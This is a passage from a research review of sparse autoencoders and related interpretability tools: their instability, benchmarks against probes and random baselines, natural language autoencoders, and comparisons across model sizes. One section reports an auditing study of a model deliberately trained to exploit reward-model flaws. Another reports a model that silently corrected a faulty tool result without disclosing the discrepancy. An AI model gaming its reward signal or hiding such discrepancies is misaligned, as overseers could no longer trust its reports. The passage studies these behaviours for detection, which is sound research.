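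Two SAEs can have no matching latents and still represent the same information. Suppose one has the directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the other has $\tfrac13(2,2,-1)$, $\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$ and $\tfrac13(2,-1,2)$. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no similarity between them exceeds 0.67, so a threshold of 0.7 finds no matches. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability arises this way, with each SAE dividing the same region differently. In support, they found that a classifier trained to recognise unstable decoder columns in one SAE worked almost as well on another. However, the region has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance.

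They also built SAEs from the latents that reappeared most often across runs. After brief tuning, the new SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. This is better evidence of reusable directions than the core that Martin-Linares and Ling distilled, because the runs were independent. But all the runs share a training objective, so their latents could still have the same flaws, such as absorption.

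For an auditor, the instability matters most when a latent is missing. If one SAE has no latent for a concept, another trained from a different seed might have one, so the missing latent is weak evidence about the subject model. Rare latents are the biggest worry because unstable latents tended to fire less often in both studies, and Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired least were the ones no other SAE shared.

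## Comparing learned features with probes, neurons and random baselines

Even a stable latent with a good explanation may not be worth the cost of finding it. The argument for training an SAE rests on three premises:

- People can't make sense of a model's neurons as they stand.
- SAEs find the features that the model itself uses.
- These features help with tasks that simpler tools do worse.

The claim about tasks is the easiest to test, because researchers can score the results without knowing which features the model really has.

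### Detecting a known concept

Researchers usually detect a known concept with a linear probe trained on labelled activations. An SAE probe uses a few latents as input instead of the raw activations. If each latent stands for one concept, an SAE probe should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, which should help when good data are scarce.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. In most tests, they selected the method that did best on validation data and then measured it on test data. They checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the test result.

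With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. SAE probes also didn't improve average performance with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression for wrong labels and for test data that differed from the training data. Logistic regression did better on average.

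One latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences because the latent doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they used each latent's value on the last token, and on 19.6% when they used its highest value anywhere in the text. But the second comparison gave the SAE probes more text than the baselines. When the baselines could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes beat them on 8.7% of datasets.

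In the 113-dataset study, SAE probes did no better when labels were noisy or when the test data differed from the training data. These conditions matter because Goodfire, an interpretability company, reasonably argues that tests with clean labels and similar training and test data may understate the practical value of SAEs.

### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to a real safety task. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The test set of 3,850 prompts came from different datasets than the training data and used different jailbreaks. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous question.

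Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single latent couldn't fit the training data, but about 20 could. These also worked on new examples of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Finetuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These did significantly worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent. Choosing too few latents therefore can't be the whole explanation.

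This, together with negative results from other groups, led the team to make SAE research a lower priority. The team didn't abandon SAEs, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

### Steering a model

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations, for example by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction during text generation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to detect and steer 500 concepts at each of four sites in two Gemma 2 chat models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is very low if any one of them is very low.

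| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent matched by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
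| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The concepts came from the labels of SAE latents, which should have favoured SAEs. But a language model wrote those labels, and Wu and colleagues say they tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Using 144 labelled examples to choose a latent for each concept instead raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So most of the gap in detection came from bad labels, not from a lack of suitable latents. Counting words does almost as well, though, so 0.917 is not an impressive score on this test.

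Better labels didn't help with steering. Linear probes detect concepts almost perfectly but steer even worse than SAE latents, so good detection doesn't guarantee good steering. The direction that best separates two sets of texts isn't necessarily one that the later layers respond to.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. They used a supervised method to select and label latents, and this brought SAEs close to LoRA on the same benchmark, so the earlier scores understated what SAEs could do. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, and using supervision removes much of the advantage of SAEs, which is that they learn without labels.

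### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

The best reply to these results is that they come from testing SAEs on the wrong task. A probe can only find a concept that someone has already thought of and collected examples for, whereas an SAE produces latents before anyone has chosen a concept, so people can look through them for concepts they didn't expect.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a related objection in a LessWrong discussion of the Google DeepMind report. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A co-author of the report replied that the update was also based on other failed applications and on known defects such as absorption, but agreed that most of the interesting uses of SAEs are in discovery and generating hypotheses.

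Smith and colleagues used latents to find formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end, which a probe could have used as a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset usually ended in a full stop, and the human texts often ended in a space.

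The most interesting case was CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

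That last comparison makes the latent look somewhat better than it is. Logistic regression had learned from the faulty labels, and a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would get every mislabelled sentence wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right. Over all the sentences, the latent and logistic regression were about equally accurate.

Logistic regression could also have led to both discoveries. The sentences on which it disagreed with CoLA's labels were mostly mislabelled too, and when the researchers ran the AI-text classifier on other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. SAEs still have a practical advantage, because many latents already have published descriptions and one dictionary can separate several causes that a probe would combine into one direction. These cases show that SAEs can be convenient for discovery, but they don't show that SAEs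 find things other methods can't.

Marks sees more value in using latents to remove a known influence when no available data isolate it. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions but relies on their gender, and every example of one profession is a man. Someone can inspect the latents the classifier uses and switch off those about gender, without collecting a new dataset. This worked in an earlier experiment, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected, but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

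### SAEs trained on random networks

Latents might be the model's own features whether or not they are useful. But an SAE could instead learn the structure of the text, as Braun, Taylor and colleagues warned when they proposed end-to-end training. One way to check is to compare against a network with random weights, which processes text but has learned nothing from it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. At the largest size, explanations of the latents predicted where they fire about as well for the randomised copies as for the trained model. The difference was clearer in small models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where a token got a new random vector each time it occurred.

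A random network still turns the same word into similar activations wherever the word occurs, so an SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday". The explanation "the word Tuesday" is then correct and gets a high score, although the network has learned nothing about days of the week.

The latents did differ between trained models and their random copies. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random copies, latents mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Karvonen and colleagues' board-game tests also separated trained models from random ones easily, because they checked for facts about the board that a network has to compute.

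If an SAE scores highly on a random network, a high score can't be evidence of anything a network has learned. SAEs may still find more in a trained network than in a random one. A clear gap between the two scores would show that the SAE responds to something learned, but not that its latents divide it up the way the model does.

### Random dictionaries

Another baseline keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze the decoder at random directions, froze the encoder at random directions, or let each decoder column move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The L0 was 160 for variance explained, 225 for probing and 160 or more for RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute can change without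 affecting others.

| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Probing with one latent (BatchTopK) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | – | Up to 0.78 |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true mainly of the one whose decoder stays near its random starting point. That baseline is much less random than it sounds, because each decoder column can turn by up to 37 degrees while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. Among 73,728 uniformly random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given feature has a similarity of about 0.1. Turning it 37 degrees towards the feature raises this to nearly 0.7. The encoder also trains freely,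 so training can adjust when each latent fires.

A random decoder is also a weak control for probing, which depends only on when latents fire and therefore only on the encoder. A random encoder is a fairer control. It scored only slightly below the fully trained SAE in probing, where chance is 0.5, so probing results are weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by luck. But only about 30% of the random encoder's latents had an automated interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The random encoder's reconstruction and RAVEL scores were also clearly lower.

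The same study tested SAEs on synthetic activations with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This supports the finding from *SynthSAEBench* that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning the right features.

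The result is weaker evidence of how many features real SAEs miss, because the setting was unusually hard. Random interference is around 45% as strong as a typical feature when about 20 features are active in only 100 dimensions, but it would be about 21% as strong with 100 features active in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. In *SynthSAEBench*, which uses 768 dimensions, Matryoshka SAEs detected the true features fairly well.

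### Whether neurons are already readable

If people can read neurons directly, there is much less reason to train an SAE on an MLP layer. Cammarata makes the boldest case for this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, but now thinks the field misread that evidence.

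Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things.

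On this account, a neuron that looks polysemantic has usually come to respond to more and more related inputs, step by step. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think that the neuron detected two unrelated things.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as "one thing".

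Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model:

- Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%.
- Given a description of a neuron written by AI agents, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron fires on a passage, in a test against random text.
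- Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching a neuron off, for strong activations.

The 95% figure has the same weakness as automated scores for SAE latents, since testing against random text barely lowers the score of descriptions that are too broad. The simulation result is stronger evidence because it measures whether the description captures the neuron activity that the rest of the model depends on.

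Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether the sparsity result holds in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9%, rather than fixing the share of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needs on a token. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

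| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's model also looks less sparse if we count its shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues had left this expert untouched. When it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert.

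None of this contradicts the claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But a person who wants to follow how a large model reaches one answer can't read hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clear each one is. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer, while most of the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 aim for 10 to 150 active latents. The comparison isn't at equal accuracy, since replacing every layer with an SAE's reconstruction would probably raise the loss by far more than 2.9%.

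Interpretable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition. The 1.3 million neurons in Gemma 3 27B all write to a residual stream with 5,376 entries, so their output directions have to overlap. Researchers most often use SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own to interpret.

### Explanations in words

A newer method does away with the dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of language models at Anthropic to pass an activation through a written description. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns from reconstruction error without labels:

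1. The verbaliser, a copy of the subject model, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, a copy of the subject model's earlier layers, reads only the explanation and outputs a vector.
3. The distance between this vector and the original activation trains both models. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through the choice of words.

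With $h$ for the activation and $z$ for the explanation, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big],$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Nothing in this loss requires readable text. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled explanations even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on text summaries written by Claude, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French hardly affects this, so the models don't seem to be using a hidden code.

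The explanations contain some fabricated claims. For a text about Korean history, one NLA explanation included a source that the text never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they describe broad themes rather than details, or when they recur on several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

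NLAs have the best evidence so far of helping researchers make discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations repeatedly suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, sometimes before any plausible clue had appeared. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

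They also compared NLAs with SAEs. AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned about these flaws. Agents with an NLA could discover this without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help in any setting. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

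The SAE was at a disadvantage, however. Both were trained on general text that didn't mention the flaws, but the NLA began as a copy of the model under investigation and so already contained its knowledge. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the relevant documents. The NLA result also depended on the layer, and the explanations from an NLA at a later layer didn't mention reward models.

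### Cost, coverage and checkability

| Tool | Cost | Coverage | Ways to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and very little compute | One known concept | New labelled examples |
| Neurons | No training, but each neuron needs a description | MLP layers only | Predict when a neuron fires, or switch it off |
| SAE | About 12 A100 hours each in Korznikov and colleagues' study | Concepts that have a latent | Predict when a latent fires, or switch it off |
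| NLA | 576 H100 hours of reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B | Anything the verbaliser can put into words | Look for repeated claims, then confirm with another method |

The training figures are for different subject models, but the difference in the compute needed to run each method is just as important. An SAE encodes a token with one matrix multiplication, while an NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Reading a 10,000-token conversation in full with an NLA therefore means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical.

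An SAE's labels are also easier to check, because each latent applies the same fixed rule to every text. A researcher can look up where a latent fires and find cases that contradict its label. An NLA writes a new explanation each time, which may include things that the activation doesn't contain. It could also miss information that the model can't express in words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

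NLA explanations and SAE latents can be used together. When a calculation tool wrongly returned 492, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers then traced the answer through SAE latents and found that one for "ends with 91" was already active on the original problem.

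## Comparing language models of different sizes

SAEs might also offer a way to compare language models with each other. If a larger model yields more interpretable latents than a smaller one, it is tempting to conclude that it knows more and can do more. That conclusion runs together three quantities:

- how many features the model represents
- how many latents an SAE recovers from it
- what the model can do, as measured by its scores on tasks

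Researchers can count latents and measure scores, but they can't count features directly. They therefore infer features from latents and then capability from features, and either inference can be wrong.

Researchers can't infer the number of features in a model from the number of live latents if the dictionary size determines that number. Suppose one model has 1 million features and another has 2 million, and a researcher trains an SAE with 65,536 latents on each. If few latents die, the count is about 65,000 for both models. If the researcher instead makes each dictionary 16 times as wide as the residual stream, the count rises with the width of the residual stream, regardless of how many features the models have.

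We can't infer a model's capability from its features if models with the same features differ in how well they use them. A model may represent that a question is about physics and still get the answer wrong. Heap and colleagues' random networks are an extreme case. Their latents can score about as well as a trained model's, but the networks can't do anything useful.

### Larger models need wider dictionaries

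In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across Pythia models of different sizes by training probes on a few neurons at a time. The best-controlled evidence from SAEs comes from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained TopK SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. They kept $k$ at 32, took activations from five-sixths of the way through each network and scaled every activation to length 1. SAEs trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew.

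This counts the latents needed to reach a given error, which isn't the same as the number of features. Keeping $k$ fixed could produce the result by itself. Suppose two models have the same million features, but a typical token activates 40 in one and 80 in the other. With only 32 active latents, the SAE must omit much more in the second model, and a wider dictionary can partly compensate with latents that combine features. Larger models may well have more features active at once, since inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed per token rose twentyfold across the Gemma 3 family.

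Larger models usually have wider residual streams, which could also make them need more latents, even if the extra dimensions contained only noise. The share of unstructured noise that the best of $n$ random directions captures is proportional to $\log n / d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Doubling $d$ therefore halves this share, and restoring it takes $n^2$ directions.

### Counting latents in four models

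Zeng and colleagues make the stronger claim that larger models "genuinely contain more decomposable factors". They used ScopeSAE, which picks a layer for each token, on four instruction-tuned models and counted the "interpretable" latents in each. The count was 433 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 for Llama-3.1-8B, about 32 times as many for a model 16 times the size.

Much else changed along with the size of the model:

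| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the residual stream | 896 | 2,048 | 3,584 | 4,096 |
| Dictionary width | 7,168 | 16,384 | 28,672 | 32,768 |
| $k$ | 32 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Layers to choose from | 13 | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| Latents counted | 433 | 5,319 | 13,229 | 14,022 |
| Share of the dictionary | 6% | 32% | 46% | 43% |

Zeng and colleagues made every dictionary eight times as wide as the residual stream and chose layers spanning the middle half of each network. All four SAEs appear to have been trained on the same 100 million tokens. But these rules give the larger models wider dictionaries, more active latents and usually more layers. The main comparison also switches from Qwen to Llama, so the subject models differ in their data and training too.

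The 32-fold difference combines a 4.6-fold increase in width with a roughly 7-fold increase in the share of latents that pass the test. The increase in share comes mostly from the smallest model. Within the Llama family, the count was 2.6 times as high at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion, with twice the width.

The test may favour larger models. A latent counts as interpretable if it fires above a strength of 15 in at least four contexts, whether or not anyone can explain it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 99.9% of latents fired at some point, so nearly all the latents not counted as interpretable had fired but failed this test. ScopeSAE standardises each activation, which makes its squared length equal to its number of entries. If the decoder columns have length 1, a latent firing at 15 contributes a squared length of 225. That is 25% of the activation's squared length in Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 5%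 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a latent has to account for a much larger share of the activation in the smaller model to reach the threshold.

The larger models have longer activations, but their larger $k$ offsets this for the average active latent, since the squared length per active latent is about 30 in all four models. However, the count depends on each latent's strongest firings, which can grow much more in the large model. An easy check would be to recount with a threshold proportional to activation length, such as 15 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B.

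The count also varies widely within a single model. On Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary TopK SAE gave between 2,675 and 3,135 latents depending on the layer, compared with 5,319 for ScopeSAE at the same width. Changing the method can therefore nearly double the count, a change almost as large as the difference between the two Llama models. The number of training tokens matters much less here, since tripling it raised the ScopeSAE count by only about 5%.

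### Latents for single words

Larger models may also have different kinds of latents. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that respond to one word. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens that activate it most strongly. A latent passed if its second-strongest activation was at least 30% below its strongest, one word and its variants made up at least 60% of the 20 tokens, and that word was complete rather than a fragment.

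| Subject model | SAE type | Width relative to residual stream | Single-token latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | ReLU | 32 times | 1.48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 7.1 times | 0.47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | JumpReLU | 4.6 times | 0.14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TopK | 8 times | Near zero |

A power law fitted to the first three rows has an exponent of −0.51, so the share would be about a third as large in a model ten times the size. Cho and colleagues call the fit descriptive, because three points are too few to distinguish a power law from other curves. They consider the two Gemma models the cleanest comparison, since both use the same tokenizer and the same type of SAE.

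Dictionaries get narrower relative to the residual stream as these models grow, but this probably doesn't explain the whole trend. On GPT-2 small, widening the dictionary from 4 to 32 times the residual stream raised the share from 0.8% to 1.48%. If the same relation held across models, the difference in relative width would account for a factor of about 1.8 in the tenfold fall from GPT-2 to Gemma 2 9B.

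The way the latents are counted is a bigger problem. The 1.48% for GPT-2 was calculated by dividing the 364 latents found across all 12 layers by the width of a single layer's dictionary. As a share of the latents in all 12 layers, the figure is 0.12%. A second detector from Cho and colleagues, which compares decoder columns with the model's token embeddings, finds 2,626 single-token latents in Gemma 2 2B, or 0.62% of all its latents. In the Llama dictionaries, the first detector finds almost none, apparently because converting those SAEs from TopK to JumpReLU changed their activations, but the second finds 2,872. The choice of SAE and detector therefore affects the result at least as much as model size does.

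Even if the decline is real, it could be because larger models represent more abstract things, or because they have more features to fit into a dictionary of 16,384 latents, which leaves fewer latents for single words.

### One dictionary for ten models

When each model has its own SAE, differences between the models are hard to distinguish from differences between the SAEs. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) instead trained one SAE on the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, and used it on all ten sizes from 14 million upwards. They collected one activation per question for 26,074 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two benchmarks of general knowledge. They then used orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which rotates each smaller model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible.

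Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts. The share jumped to about 95% between 160 and 410 million parameters. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts.

The alignment could also explain the jump. One measure of its quality compares the angles between pairs of questions, before and after rotation, with those in the largest model. The match is poor for the smallest model, with a correlation of 0.34, and improves sharply from 410 million parameters, the size at which the concepts appear. The SAE has $k = 1$, so every question activates exactly one latent in every model. If few concepts are active, thousands of questions must activate the same few latents. A constant offset left over from an imperfect alignment could cause this even if the model distinguished the subjects well.

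The concepts are also coarse, since the SAE has only 512 latents. One latent that Sawmya and colleagues count under chemistry is labeled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis". They checked each label on just ten texts. They also don't compare the activated concepts with the models' benchmark scores, although they used the benchmark questions.

Sawmya and colleagues also applied the same SAE to earlier checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between training steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. The model probably didn't forget a third of its concepts and then relearn them. The researchers mention that the representations may have been reorganised, and a fixed dictionary can't distinguish a concept that has moved from one that is missing.

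### Matching latents by when they fire

Comparing when latents fire avoids the need to align two models' directions. *Towards Universality* (2024) does this for a Pythia transformer and Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. It records the activations of every latent in both models on 1 million tokens and looks for each Pythia latent's best match:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \text{corr}(v_i, w_j)$$

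Here $v_i$ lists the activations of Pythia latent $i$ on all the tokens, and $w_j$ lists those of Mamba latent $j$. Both models have 768 entries in the residual stream and 24,576 latents per dictionary. The formula would also work for models of different sizes, provided they split the text into the same tokens.

Taking the best of many candidates makes some matches look better than they are, especially for rare latents. Two latents that each fire on five of the million tokens, always at the same strength, have a correlation of about 0.2 if they share just one of those tokens. If all 24,576 candidates fire this rarely and independently, a given latent has about a 46% chance of sharing a token with at least one of them. A wider dictionary offers more candidates, so widening it along with the model raises the match rate even if the models are no more alike.

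A match rate between two models also needs a baseline, which is the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs shared only 30% to 42% of their latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues found about 75% with a more lenient comparison. Without this baseline, a 40% match between a small and a large model could mean that they have little in common or that they are as similar as the method can detect.

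### Following latents through training

Crosscoders make the match part of training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used them to join 32 checkpoints of the same model. With $a^\theta(x)$ for the activation at checkpoint $\theta$, the crosscoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta_{\text{dec}} .$$

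All checkpoints share the latents' activations, but each has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent can point in a different direction at each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, the sparsity penalty shrinks the latent's decoder column there towards zero. The column's length therefore shows roughly when the feature appears.

Ge and colleagues found that most latents either exist in the randomly initialized network or begin to form around step 1,000. Each latent's directions before and after that step are nearly at right angles, and the direction keeps turning afterwards, but more slowly. This helps explain the difficulty with Sawmya and colleagues' fixed dictionary. Latents that respond to the previous token appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appear after step 10,000. In a sample of 100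 latents, a language model tended to rate the later ones as more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31.

Sharing one dictionary across checkpoints doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares a shared dictionary of 8,192 latents with a separate SAE for each checkpoint of Pythia-160M. At every checkpoint, the variance explained by the shared dictionary is within 0.1 of that explained by the separate SAE, even though the shared dictionary activates 1.9% to 3.5% of its latents and the separate SAEs activate 11% to 14% of theirs.

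Ge and colleagues also linked latents to the model's abilities. On tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, removing a few dozen latents disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Because the tasks are simple and the researchers chose the latents for their effect on those tasks, the results show that particular latents matter for particular skills, but not that having more latents means a model is more capable.

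Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure when each latent matters. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about 1 billion parameters, and estimated how much removing a latent would harm the model's grammar at each checkpoint. With $E_c$ for this effect at checkpoint $c$, the relative indirect effect is

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|E_c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_{c'}|} .$$

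In Pythia-1B, a latent for plural nouns that refer to people scores 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, which means it matters most at the middle checkpoint. Each score is a share of the latent's total effect across the three checkpoints, so a latent with a tiny effect can still score close to 1 at one of them. Bayazit and colleagues therefore start with the latents that have the largest effects.

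Their data also show why changes in features don't translate directly into capability. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on a grammar test mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle-layer activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. The model may have been learning things that the test doesn't measure, or representing the same things differently. The number of new latents would rise in either case.

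Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders for two model sizes, but the dictionaries differ too much in size for a fair comparison. The Pythia-160M dictionary has 98,304 latents, 128 times the width of that model's residual stream, while the Pythia-6.9B dictionary has 32,768, or 8 times the width of its residual stream. The smaller model's latents filled a larger share of the available dimensions, which the researchers attribute to the larger model's narrow dictionary.

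A single crosscoder could cover two models of different sizes, because each model would have its own encoder and decoder matrices. The models would share one set of latents, so the dictionary width and sparsity limit would be the same for both. A latent with a long decoder column only in the larger model would be a candidate for a feature that the smaller model lacks.

### What the open collections allow

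Open collections of SAEs save researchers from training every SAE themselves. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, for example, covers five sizes of Gemma 3. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model SAE has a chat version, so researchers can study the effects of size and chat training separately. However, five sizes provide only five data points for studying any relation between SAE latents and model capability.

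*Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, has fewer sizes but allows some unusually well-matched comparisons. For the five dense models, the dictionary is 16 times as wide as the residual stream, so width again grows with size. The two mixture-of-experts models have small residual streams for their total number of parameters, which gives several pairs with the same dimensions:

| Pair of models | Residual stream | Width | $k$ | Main difference |
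|---|---|---|---|---|
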